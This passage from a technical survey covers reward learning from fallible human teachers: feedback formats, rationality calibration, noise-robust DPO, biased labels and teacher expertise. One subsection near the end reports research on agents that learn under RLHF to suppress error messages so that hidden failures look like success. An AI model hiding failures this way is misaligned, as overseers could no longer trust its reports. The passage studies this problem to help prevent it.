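A learner can sometimes produce its own feedback on each step by restarting from the middle of a solution, finishing it many times and counting the successes. Jia and colleagues prove that a good reward for a step is how much it raises the expected result, known as its advantage. In the ten-option example, restarting works well for a learner that is already good. If it gets each later step right 80% of the time, it succeeds in 41% of attempts after a right first step and never after a wrong one. A learner that guesses at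 random succeeds once in 10,000 attempts even after a right first step, so it would need tens of thousands of attempts to notice the difference.

### Training language models on error messages

The methods so far use feedback during a single task, but text can also change a model permanently. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduce self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), in which a model acts as its own teacher:

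1. The model answers a question, for example by writing a program.
2. The environment returns text, such as a runtime error or a failed test.
3. The same model reads the question and this text, then recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token of its original answer.
4. Training moves the model's original predictions toward the recalculated ones.

The training signal for each token is the logarithm of a ratio: the token's probability with the error message divided by its probability without it. If the error message lowers a token's probability from 60% to 15%, the signal is log(0.25), or about −1.4. Tokens unrelated to the error get a signal near zero. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, instead compares the rewards of several attempts at the same question and gives every token in an attempt the same signal.

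On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, an eight-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. The written feedback came from the programming environment, not people.

The error messages may not account for the whole gain. When one attempt at a problem succeeds, SDPO also shows it to the model as a sample solution. In tests on science questions and tool use, the environment returned no text, so successful attempts were the only feedback. SDPO still averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. Some of its advantage therefore comes from making better use of correct answers the model finds itself.

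### Training on critiques

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses critiques in ordinary language. During training, a model answers a question, receives a critique and tries again. Afterwards it has to do well on the first attempt, without a critique. The paper uses two training methods for this. Self-distillation teaches the model to give its revised answers on the first attempt, and feedback modeling teaches it to predict the critique.

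Self-distillation weights each revised answer by its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. Critiques often make nearly all the revised answers right, so comparing those answers only with one another would leave almost nothing to learn from.

The learner was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 235 billion wrote the critiques. The table shows accuracy on the first attempt. The second GRPO column is for a model that received critiques before its second attempts in training but had no special method for learning from them.

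| Task | Before training | GRPO, no critiques | GRPO with critiques | Self-distillation | Feedback modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
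| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |

The gains were large on two of the puzzles and much smaller in mathematics. On Binary Matrix, just showing the critiques during training worked nearly as well as the new methods. In creative writing, where a language model also graded the results, self-distillation scored 8.80 out of 10 on LitBench, compared with 6.83 for GRPO.

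To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each one with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse, so the model was learning from more than a second attempt. But the critic was about 29 times as large as the learner, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the text format from that of a more capable teacher. A person who writes vague or mistaken critiques might help much less.

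Mistakes in the written feedback would probably affect these methods differently. In Song and colleagues' self-distillation, when a bad critique leads to a wrong revision, the revision earns a low reward, so training discourages it. Their feedback modeling doesn't check critiques this way, so it trains the model to predict bad ones too. SDPO also relies on the text when an attempt fails, which is reasonable for error messages but riskier for human opinions.

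### Limiting the harm from misleading comments

A designer can also limit the influence of comments. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) describes a system that helps a person choose a language model. In each round, the person compares answers from two models and may add a comment such as "I need a cheap model". Another language model then marks which candidates fit the comment, and CUPID adds a limited bonus to the scores of those candidates.

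The analysis defines κ as the bonus of the truly best candidate minus the largest bonus of any other. Without comments, the regret in a round is at most w, the width of the learner's uncertainty about the candidate it picks. With comments, the limit is the larger of w − κ and zero, plus a term for uncertainty about what the person wants. Helpful comments make κ positive and lower the limit. If a misleading comment gives a worse candidate a bonus of 0.2 and the best one none, κ is −0.2 and the limit rises by 0.2.

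Nguyen and colleagues describe the harm from misleading comments as only additive, but it can still become large. If comments mislead the learner by the same amount in every round, the extra regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the ordinary regret grows roughly with the square root of that number. The extra regret would eventually exceed the ordinary regret. The guarantee is therefore reassuring when bad comments are occasional, but much less so when a person is consistently wrong about what she wants.

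In tests with simulated users, comments reduced the average number of rounds before CUPID settled on a suitable model from 2.8 to 1.9. In another test, where the goal was to find the best model for mathematics, CUPID received adversarial, unchanging and meaningless comments. Its final choice scored about 79 out of 100, compared with 72 and 59 for two methods that used no comments. In a related test without the bad comments, CUPID scored 100, while the other two methods scored the same as before. The bad comments may therefore have lowered its score by about 21 points, although the tests also differed in the information CUPID had about the models.

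Fifty-one people then used CUPID and a comparison-only system without knowing which was which. They rated CUPID's choices as cheaper and of similar or better quality. But CUPID also took prices into account and chose its comparisons differently, so the ratings don't show how much the written comments contributed.

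## Which format should a learner request from a fallible person?

A demonstration usually conveys the most information if the teacher is reliable, at least at the start of learning. A comparison can convey more if the teacher is unreliable, even though it has only two possible answers. The learner therefore needs to know how reliable the teacher is in each format, and overestimating her reliability tends to do more harm than underestimating it.

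### Every answer as a choice

To weigh one format against another, a learner needs a common model of them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. The learner has to know which options the person had and what behavior each option stands for. It then assumes that she picks option c with probability

e^(β·r(c)) / Σ e^(β·r(c′)),

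where r(c) is the reward of the behavior that c stands for, β is the rationality coefficient, and the sum covers all the options. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The table applies the formula to three formats.

| Format | Options | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison, A preferred | Behaviors A and B | e^(β·r(A)) / (e^(β·r(A)) + e^(β·r(B))) |
| Demonstration of d | Every behavior x she could have shown | e^(β·r(d)) / Σ e^(β·r(x)) |
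| Emergency stop | Stop the robot or let it continue | e^(β·r(stopped)) / (e^(β·r(stopped)) + e^(β·r(continued))) |

A robot can't calculate the reward of having its off switch pressed, so Jeon and colleagues treat the person's decision as a choice between two behaviors. Stopping the robot means choosing what it has done so far followed by standing still for the rest of the time, and letting it continue means choosing its whole plan. If the rest of the plan would lose two points and standing still would lose none, a person with β = 1 stops the robot 88% of the time.

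After each answer, the learner multiplies the probability of each candidate reward function by the probability of that answer if the function were correct, then rescales the results to add up to one. Answers in different formats update the same set of probabilities, so the learner can combine them as long as the errors are independent.

The model also helps a robot interpret written instructions. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The robot can consider what else she could have said and infer that she wants it to reach its goal by a dry route.

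A demonstration can mislead the learner because the learner has to guess which behaviors the person considered. If she shows a robot the long way round because she doesn't know about a shortcut, the robot may conclude that she dislikes the shortcut. In a comparison, the learner doesn't have to guess the options because it chose them.

### Picking the most informative question

The model allows a learner to calculate in advance how much it can expect to learn from a question. The expected information gain is

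Σ b(r) · P(c | r) · log₂(P(c | r) / P(c)),

summed over all reward functions r and all possible answers c. Here b(r) is the probability that the learner currently gives to r, P(c | r) comes from the formula for that format, and P(c) is the average of P(c | r) over all the reward functions. The learner calculates this for every question it could ask in every format and asks the one with the highest value. Jeon and colleagues point out that it can also take into account how much of the person's time each question costs.

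The gain equals the learner's uncertainty about the teacher's answer minus the part that comes from the teacher's own randomness. If two films are equally good under every candidate reward function, her choice between them is as unpredictable as a coin toss, but the gain is zero because all the uncertainty comes from her randomness.

Jeon and colleagues tested the choice between demonstrations and comparisons with a simulated teacher that never made mistakes. The learner had to learn how much the teacher valued three color features in a grid world, a map of squares through which an agent moves. Each perfect answer ruled out some reward functions, so the learner picked the question expected to leave the fewest. In ten-question runs averaged across 50 true reward functions, demonstrations were the better choice early on and comparisons were better later. A learner that could use both ended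 with less regret than one limited to demonstrations, and reached that level in fewer questions than one limited to comparisons.

### Why comparisons suit an unreliable teacher

That order can reverse when the teacher makes mistakes. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) calculated the information gain from demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops for simulated teachers with different values of β, each teacher having the same β for all three formats. Demonstrations gave the most information when β was high, but comparisons gave more when it was low.

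For example, suppose the film teacher values one film in a catalogue of 100 at one point and the other 99 at zero. The learner has narrowed her favorite down to four equally likely films. It can ask her to pick any film from the catalogue, which is a simple kind of demonstration, or to compare two of the four.

| β | Chance that she picks her favorite from the catalogue | Information from the pick | Chance that she prefers her favorite if it is one of the two | Information from the comparison |
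|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.01 bits | 73% | 0.08 bits |
| 3 | 17% | 0.24 bits | 95% | 0.36 bits |
| 4 | 36% | 0.61 bits | 98% | 0.44 bits |
| 5 | 60% | 1.12 bits | 99% | 0.47 bits |
| No errors | 100% | 2 bits | 100% | 0.5 bits |

The same β produces very different error rates in the two formats. When she picks from the catalogue, each of the 99 other films has a small chance of being her choice, but these chances add up. Most of the wrong picks are also useless, because the learner had already ruled those films out. The comparison leaves those films out, but it never gives more than half a bit, because half the time her favorite isn't one of the two.

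Asking her to pick from the four remaining films would give more information than the comparison at any level of β, yielding 0.17 bits at β = 1. The advantage of a comparison over a demonstration therefore comes from leaving out irrelevant options, which a short list can also do.

Ghosal and colleagues explain their result with a similar example, in which demonstrators often choose cautious options that reveal little. They also show that comparisons do worse when the teacher's taste could vary in many ways, because a question about two options will then probably concern something she doesn't care about. Earlier robotics projects had followed a fixed rule of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons. That order suits a teacher who demonstrates well, but Ghosal and colleagues' results are evidence against using it as a fixed rule.

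### Measuring a person's reliability

A learner can estimate β by giving the person a task whose reward function it already knows. It asks her to give feedback as if that reward function were her own, then finds the value of β that makes her answers most probable. For example, if she compares many pairs of options whose rewards differ by one point and gets 95% of them right, β is about 3. She may find demonstrations much harder than comparisons, so the learner has to estimate β separately for each format.

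Developers usually set β to 1 or another fixed value for every format. Ghosal and colleagues compared this default with calibration in a grid world of 100 colored squares. They calibrated β with 20 answers per format from a simulated teacher, five for each of four known reward functions. The learner then had to infer a new reward function from five answers. With very noisy teachers, it did much better with the calibrated β than with the default, and about as well as with the true β. Calibration also helped with some simulated teachers whose mistakes weren't random, such as short-sighted ones, but not with over-optimistic ones.

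Overestimating β hurt the learner much more than underestimating it. When the teacher makes a mistake, the probability of her answer under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. A correct answer can't do comparable damage, because in a comparison its probability under the true reward function is at least one half, whatever β the learner assumes.

Suppose the teacher's true β is 1 and she answers four comparisons, three correctly and one wrongly. Under her true reward function, the two films in each pair differ by one point. A false reward function agrees with all four of her answers, but according to it the films in each pair differ by only a quarter of a point. If both functions were equally likely beforehand, the learner's conclusion depends on β as follows:

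| Assumed β | More probable reward function | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | True | 1.05 to 1 |
| 1 | True | 1.05 to 1 |
| 5 | False | 56 to 1 |

Assuming a β ten times too low makes almost no difference here, but assuming one five times too high makes the learner almost certain of the wrong answer, because it then assigns almost no probability to the teacher having made a mistake.

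Ghosal and colleagues also argue that if the teacher never errs, the true reward function is among the most probable ones for any assumed β. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula, and the claim doesn't hold in general, because a reward function that exaggerates the gap between two films makes a correct answer more probable than the true reward function does. Their simulations support the practical advice to err on the low side. Underestimating β barely affected how well the learner acted, though it made the learner's reward estimates less accurate.

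A low guess for β can also lead the learner to request the wrong format. In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for emergency stops and 10 for comparisons, while the default was 1 for all three. Using the true values mattered most when the learner was choosing its questions, because the default understated how reliable the comparisons were. In another simulation, where the default was 10 and the true values were between 0.1 and 1, using the true values mattered more for interpreting the answers than for choosing the questions.

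### The test with people

Ghosal and colleagues tested calibration on seven people. Each person worked from five tables showing how many points every color was worth, and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each table. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by having the agent move six times a second and keep sliding in its last direction if the person didn't press a key in time. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how long each path spent on each color.

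For each table, the researchers estimated β from the same person's answers on the other four, for a total of 35 trials. Calibrating β this way, rather than setting it to 1, significantly improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02). It made no significant difference to learning from comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The improvement was clearest when the learner could choose between the two formats (p = 0.0001).

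These p-values treat the 35 trials as independent, although they came from only seven people. The study is good evidence that calibration helps when one format is much harder than another. It doesn't show how often formats differ that much in difficulty outside the laboratory, or that people generally compare better than they demonstrate.

Calibration also depends on people adopting a reward function that isn't theirs, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult in some settings. People may well apply a printed table of points more consistently than their own taste. The calibrated β would then be too high for questions about their real preferences, and overestimating β is more harmful than underestimating it.

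### Reward ambiguity when the answers are perfect

A teacher with a very high β rarely errs, and the best format then depends on how many questions the learner can ask. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) study the limiting case, a teacher who knows the true reward function and never errs. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and the reward ambiguity is the volume of those that remain.

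With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave less ambiguity than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops. In the main step of the proof, a perfect demonstration shows that one behavior is at least as good as every other from the same starting point, and the learner could get each of these facts from a comparison. Comparisons can also rank two bad behaviors, while demonstrations of the best behavior may not reveal which of the two is better.

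The theorem requires at least one comparison whose result doesn't follow from corrections. It also allows the learner to compare behaviors that start in different places, whereas a correction always keeps the same starting point. If all behaviors start in the same place, unlimited corrections can express any comparison, and the difference between the two formats disappears.

The extra information from comparisons is useful mainly when the environment changes. If the teacher has demonstrated the best behavior from every starting point, that behavior is optimal in that environment under every reward function the demonstrations haven't ruled out. The ranking of two bad behaviors starts to matter when they are the only ones available in a new environment. Larian and colleagues also prove that even unlimited perfect feedback in one environment can leave ambiguity that only feedback from another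 environment can remove.

The order changes when the learner asks only a few questions. In a simple grid world, five demonstrations left less ambiguity than five answers in any other format, because each demonstration rules out many alternatives. Comparisons came close to demonstrations after 15 to 20 questions, while corrections and emergency stops still left much more ambiguity after 20. These results agree with the simulation by Jeon and colleagues.

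The choice of question can matter more than the choice of format. In another set of grid worlds, where the agent has to avoid lava, Larian and colleagues picked questions at random and found that emergency stops worked better than comparisons. Lava was the most important feature of the reward, and the stops came just before the agent entered it, while two randomly chosen paths rarely differed in whether they touched it.

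### Six formats side by side

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* is the broadest test, covering six formats in ten simulated environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and highway driving. For most formats, a program judged 10,000 segments of behavior, each up to 50 steps long. It rated the segments from 1 to 10, compared them, corrected them or demonstrated something better. It also gave descriptions, which assign a score to a type of situation, and compared descriptions with each other. The researchers trained a reward model on each format, then used that model to train a new agent.

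Several formats worked at least as well as ordinary comparisons. Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally did best, although demonstrations were best in the environment with a swimming robot.

But no person could supply these descriptions. The program sorted every recorded combination of situation and action into 10,000 clusters, then gave the learner the average true reward of each cluster. A human teacher would have to put exact scores on thousands of averaged joint angles and motor commands. The descriptions also gave the reward at individual moments, while a rating or comparison covered a whole segment. Their success shows how useful such detailed information would be, but it is little evidence of how well people's verbal descriptions would work.

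The researchers then added errors to the feedback. In the two walking-robot environments they highlight, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost the most accuracy, measured as correlation with the true reward. Those trained on descriptions lost less, and those trained on demonstrations started out less accurate but changed less. The agents' performance was often surprisingly stable, and moderate errors sometimes even improved it, especially when the feedback consisted of corrections. A reward model's accuracy poorly predicted how well the agent trained on it performed.

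These results don't show which format best withstands human error. The researchers tried to add a comparable amount of noise to every format, but the same amount can affect formats differently. Noise moved a rating up or down the scale. It changed a comparison only if it reversed the order of the two rewards, so mistakes were concentrated on pairs with similar rewards. For demonstrations, the program slightly altered the recorded positions and actions, which is unlike what a person does when demonstrating badly. Ghosal and colleagues measured how noisy each format was for the same people, whereas this study had to assume those noise levels.

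Reducing the number of answers hurt ratings and descriptions more than comparisons. Part of that loss may come from the method, because the program had set its rating scale and clusters using the full dataset. A small sample of those ratings and descriptions therefore isn't quite the same as a small dataset collected from scratch.

Combining the formats gave mixed results. The researchers averaged the predictions of all six reward models, either equally or with more weight for models that seemed more certain. The combination matched the best single format with one robot, HalfCheetah, but with another, Walker2d, it did no better than the average format and sometimes worse. In preliminary tests on an earlier version of HalfCheetah, corrections were the weakest format, and every pair of formats that excluded them did better than either format alone. Including a poor format in the average can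 therefore give worse results than using a good format alone. The model by Jeon and colleagues addresses this by giving a format with a low β less influence on the result, but the learner must first know each β.

### Asking which feature mattered

A learner can also improve a comparison by asking for the reason behind it. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) apply this to a self-driving car that learns how its owner wants it to drive. The car shows her two simulated drives and asks which she prefers, then which feature was most responsible for the difference. She chooses from seven features, including the car's speed and its distance from other cars.

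The probability that she names feature f is

e^(β·d(f)) / Σ e^(β·d(i)),

where d(f) is the feature's weight in the reward multiplied by how much the two drives differ in that feature, and the sum covers all seven. Suppose speed accounts for one point of difference, lane position for 0.2 points and the other features for nothing. With β at 2.5, she names speed 65% of the time. The learner treats her explanation as evidence that may be wrong, so a mistaken one makes the true reward function less probable without ruling it out. The rule learners that accept every explanation as correct have no such protection.

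In simulations with up to 40 questions, the car learned the true reward function faster with feature questions than with comparisons alone, whether or not the simulated driver made mistakes. As her answers about features became more random, the benefit shrank until the car learned about as well as from comparisons alone.

A less expected result of the pilot study with a few real people was that their comparisons seemed more reliable when feature questions accompanied them. The researchers estimated that β was 1.6 without the questions and 5.65 with them, which would raise the share of right answers from 69% to 94% for two drives that differ by half a point. Thinking about the reason for a choice may have helped people compare, and the participants thought it did. But for comparisons with feature questions, the car also chose pairs of drives that differed in only a few features, which may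 have been easier to compare.

In the main study, ten students with driving experience taught the car twice, answering 20 queries with feature questions and 20 without. They then chose between the two resulting driving styles in ten new situations, and preferred the one learned with feature questions 74% of the time. But students could give two answers to each query with a feature question, so the car received up to 40 answers with that method and 20 with the other. The study therefore shows that adding a feature question helps, but not that it helps more than adding another comparison would.

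Drivers could skip a feature question if they were unsure. In a simulation with one true reward function, the learner assigned nearly correct reward functions a probability of about 0.8 after 40 queries when skipping was allowed, compared with 0.6 when it was not. When the learner also tried to predict which questions the driver would skip and chose its queries accordingly, the probability fell to 0.23. Basu and colleagues suspect that their query selection method worked badly with this more realistic model of the driver.

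Feature questions also require features that people can understand. A driver can say that speed mattered to her, but she can't name a feature that exists only as a pattern of numbers inside a neural network.

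## Which teacher errors can more data repair?

More data can repair random errors, though the amount needed rises steeply with the error rate. It can't repair a consistent bias, and only makes the learner more certain of the wrong reward. A teacher who lacks knowledge can make random errors by guessing or consistent ones by acting on a mistaken belief. Much of the disagreement in RLHF data isn't error, and methods that treat it as error can erase what a minority of people want.

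### The price of random flips

In the Bradley–Terry model, mistakes are rare when one option is clearly better. But a teacher who presses the wrong button can get an easy pair wrong as often as a hard one. To model such slips, suppose that a share η of her answers come out reversed. If she means to choose A with probability p, the learner sees her choose A with probability

q = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = η + (1 − 2η)p.

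A small change in the rewards moves this probability only 1 − 2η times as far as before. The Fisher information equals the square of that movement divided by q(1 − q). For evenly matched options, p and q are both one half, so the divisor stays the same and the information is multiplied by (1 − 2η)². The learner therefore needs 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many comparisons for the same accuracy. The table also gives the factor for options that differ by three points of reward.

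| Share of answers flipped | Data needed, evenly matched options | Data needed, three points apart |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 4.1 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 18 times |
| 40% | 25 times | 134 times |

Flips harm learning more when the options are far apart because the learner estimates a large gap from the few times the teacher picks the worse option, and it can't distinguish those choices from flips.

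These figures assume that the learner knows η. A learner that ignores the flips underestimates the gaps however much data it has. At η = 10%, it estimates a true gap of three points as 1.8. But the learner still gets the order of every pair right, because q is above one half whenever p is.

### Corrections that are right more than half the time

The halving search for a cutoff date can't recover from a wrong answer, but a learner can if it keeps every date and gives each one a weight. If 10% of answers are wrong, the learner multiplies the weight of the dates that fit an answer by 0.9 and the weight of the others by 0.1, then asks the question that splits the total weight most evenly. If a wrong answer lowers a date's weight, later answers can raise it again. Ignoring smaller terms, finding one of 1,024 dates takes ten answers if none are wrong, about 19 if 10% are wrong and about 53 if 25%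 are wrong.

Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe (2017), in *A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning*, extended this search to corrections. The learner proposes a complete solution, such as a ranking of ten films, and the teacher either accepts it or fixes one mistake. Her answer is right with probability p, which must be above one half, and otherwise it can be as misleading as possible. With N candidate solutions, the learner needs at most log₂ N answers if she never errs, and about

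log₂ N / (1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

if she sometimes does. Ten films have about 3.6 million possible orders, so the learner needs at most 21 corrections without errors, about 41 if one in ten is wrong and about 115 if one in four is. When p is close to one half, this number grows in proportion to 1/(2p − 1)², which is the same law as for flipped comparisons.

The guarantee depends on the kind of correction. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe represent the candidate solutions as points in a network, with a link wherever a single correction leads from one solution to another. Every right correction must be a step along a shortest path to the true solution. The learner can then always propose a central solution, so that any correction is compatible with at most half of the candidates' remaining weight. In a ranking of films, pointing out two neighboring films in the wrong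 order meets the shortest-path condition. But if the teacher may swap any two films, no such network exists, and the proof fails. The guarantee also requires the teacher's errors to be independent when a question is repeated.

### Training on noisy preferences

Most recent work on noisy preferences concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, gave an early guarantee for DPO with random flips. Let L be the ordinary training loss for a recorded preference and L′ the loss for the opposite preference. Their method replaces L with

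((1 − η)L − ηL′) / (1 − 2η).

At η = 10%, this is 1.125L − 0.125L′. A flip swaps L and L′ in one pair out of ten, and averaged over all pairs, the L′ terms cancel and leave the loss for clean data. Like the calculation above, the theorem requires roughly 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many comparisons.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method with a simulated teacher, a program that preferred the more positive of two film reviews, and flipped 40% of its preferences. Ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.99 on clean data and 0.88 on the flipped data, while robust DPO reached 0.99 on the flipped data. In theory, flipping 40% of the preferences means that learning requires 25 times as much data, so the full recovery suggests that the 10,000 training pairs were far more than this task needed. With a separate reward model, the corrected loss raised the reward from 0.78 to only 0.94.

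The correction needs η, which developers rarely know for human data. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, cite estimates that 20% to 40% of pairs in real datasets are noisy, which would multiply the data needed for evenly matched pairs by anything from 2.8 to 25. They propose the loss

−log((e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1)), with a = η/(1 − η),

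where Δ is the model's lead for the answer recorded as better. Apart from a constant, this is the negative logarithm of q, so training on it means fitting the Bradley–Terry model with flips built in. It gives little weight to pairs on which the model strongly disagrees with the label. If the model prefers the other answer by five points, ordinary training pushes it toward the label with 99% of full strength, but this loss with η = 10% pushes with only 5%.

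Wang, Liu and colleagues also prove that knowing an upper limit on the flip rate η is enough. Their proof assumes that without flips, everyone would always prefer the same answer. If people's real preferences vary as in the Bradley–Terry model, overestimating η exaggerates the gaps between answers' scores. For example, if there are no flips but η is set to 20%, a one-point lead becomes about two points, though the answers stay in the right order.

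Similar methods can help with rankings, but rankings can be wrong in more ways, since four answers have one right order and 23 wrong ones. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' version for rankings treats all the wrong orders as equally likely, though a person is surely more likely to swap two neighbors than to reverse the whole list. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) instead prepares for the worst wrong ranking, which is the reverse of the model's current order, so sorting is enough to find it. In language-model experiments, this improved results on noisy rankings with little loss on clean ones.

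### A bias that more data confirms

Suppose a teacher wants accurate answers but always picks the longer one, perhaps because it looks more thorough. The learner considers two reward functions, one that scores the more accurate answer a point higher and one that scores the longer answer a point higher. When the longer answer is also more accurate, her choice fits both functions equally well. When the longer answer is less accurate, her choice has a probability of 73% under the length function and 27% under the accuracy function, so it multiplies the odds in favor of the length function by 2.7.

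If half the pairs are of the second kind and the learner starts with even odds, 10 comparisons make length 148 times as probable as accuracy, and 20 make it about 22,000 times as probable. Even if the learner started with odds of a million to one in favor of accuracy, length would become more probable after 14 pairs of the second kind. Assuming a lower rationality coefficient only delays this shift, and asking more people doesn't help if they share the bias.

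Better questions can help, such as asking her to compare two answers of equal length, so that her bias toward longer answers can't affect her choice and it reveals her view of accuracy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends separate labels for style, along with evaluations that control for length. A richer format that still asks for one overall judgment, such as a score or a graded preference, would only record the same bias in more detail. Asking for her reasons might expose the bias if she says that length impressed her. But if she says "more accurate" out of habit, her answer would conceal the bias, and a learner that trusts her explanations would have a second wrong signal.

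Methods designed for randomly flipped labels can make a bias worse. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a language model on human preferences after reversing some labels, either at random or to favor shorter answers. They tested Dr.DPO, a noise-robust method from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) that gives less weight to pairs that appear unreliable. When they reversed 20% of the labels to favor shorter answers, Dr.DPO did worse than ordinary DPO.

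The paper's own method, GAPO, makes a small change to the model that weakens its preferences as much as possible on average across a batch of pairs. It then gives less weight to the pairs whose preferences weaken most. GAPO was the most accurate method under both kinds of noise, but noise still lowered its score. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of answers to instructions, reversing 20% of the labels at random lowered GAPO's score from 35.7 to 27.8 and that of a standard method without noise correction from 32.1 to 25.1. GAPO lost slightly more points, though it still scored higher.

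Other methods discard suspicious pairs. According to *PORT* (2026), filtering with a reward model adds that model's mistakes and may discard a whole pair when only part of an answer is flawed. A filter trained on biased preferences may also keep the biased labels and discard the correct ones.

### Teachers who see only part of what happened

Even a careful, unbiased teacher can reward the wrong behavior if she can't see everything the AI does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes an AI agent that installs software while the teacher sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so an empty log may mean either that it didn't attempt an installation or that it hid a failure.

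Suppose a failure with a visible error is worth −5 points, a hidden failure −6, and no attempt 0. If the teacher thinks an empty log has a 10% chance of hiding a failure and a 90% chance of meaning no attempt, its expected value to her is −0.6. With a rationality coefficient of 1, she prefers the empty log to a visible error 99% of the time. RLHF then trains the agent to hide its failures, although a hidden failure is worse than a visible one. More comparisons of the same kind reinforce the mistake, as they do for the teacher who favors length.

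She can also be too suspicious. If an empty log makes her doubt that an installation succeeded, the agent learns to print long logs that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They call the opposite fault, where behavior looks better than it is, deceptive inflation. They prove that if RLHF favors behavior that isn't the best and rejects the behavior that is, the favored behavior must have at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

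A learner that knows what the teacher believes on seeing each log can correct for those beliefs. In four tests with a simulated teacher, this correction produced the best behavior three times, while ordinary RLHF never did. Lang and colleagues attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback had left the rewards partly undetermined. In the installation example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Even unlimited comparisons determine only the average value of those two outcomes, so a reward function that gives an enormous reward for suppressing errors fits the data as well as the true one.

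Scores or degrees of preference for the same logs wouldn't resolve this. Unlimited comparisons already show how much better the teacher expects one log to be than another, so scores could add only the absolute level. She needs to see more, for example by inspecting the full record in a sample of cases. Written feedback could help if she writes "I can't tell whether this was installed", but a confident comment based on the log would repeat her mistaken belief. Lang and colleagues also suggest letting her question the agent, though she would also have to verify its answers.

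### Teachers who know different things

A teacher who is aware that she doesn't know the answer may guess, which produces random errors. Suppose each question falls within the expertise of one of four teachers, and the other three would guess between the two answers at random. If the learner picks a teacher at random and can't identify the expert, three quarters of the answers are guesses. Half of those are right by luck, so the flip rate is 37.5%, and evenly matched pairs take 16 times as much data as they would with the expert alone. If the learner can identify the expert for each question but still picks teachers at random, it can ignore the guesses and needs only four times as much data as with the expert alone.

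Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, study a less extreme version, in which each teacher's rationality coefficient depends on the question. They trained simulated robots on comparisons from four simulated teachers with different specialties. A walking robot earned an average reward of 259 when the learner chose teachers at random and 890 when it always asked the most expert teacher. In a pole-balancing task, the reward rose from 396 to 756, but results varied widely across the five runs.

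The learner in these tests was given each teacher's exact level of expertise on every question. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that this isn't possible with people, and report that estimating expertise from the answers looks difficult. Some questions also fall outside everybody's expertise, such as a comparison between two clips from different specialties. Choosing pairs of similar clips avoids this problem, but it lowered the reward in the balancing task to 580, possibly because comparing clips that are too similar provides little information.

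More data won't help if nonexperts make the same mistake instead of guessing, as when they prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one. Changing the feedback format helps only if the teacher knows enough to give the new kind of feedback, as with the junior doctors who can say which of two patients is sicker. Explanations and corrections require more knowledge than comparisons and give a nonexpert more opportunities to be wrong.

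### Letting the teacher say "I don't know"

A learner needs less extra data when a teacher abstains on questions she can't answer than when she guesses. If she guesses on a share c of questions, half of her guesses are wrong, so the flip rate is c/2 and the learner needs 1/(1 − c)² times as many questions for evenly matched pairs. If she abstains on them instead, the learner loses only those answers and needs 1/(1 − c) times as many questions. When she doesn't know the answer to half the questions, the learner needs twice as many if she abstains and four times as many if she guesses.

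Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, prove a similar result for finding a cutoff to within ε. They assume that the teacher is less certain near the cutoff. At distance Δ from it, she knows the answer with probability Δ^γ, where γ sets how quickly her certainty fades. If she guesses when she doesn't know, the learner needs on the order of ε^(−2γ) questions, but if she abstains, it needs only ε^(−γ). With γ = 1 and ε = 1%, guessing requires 10,000 questions and abstaining 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

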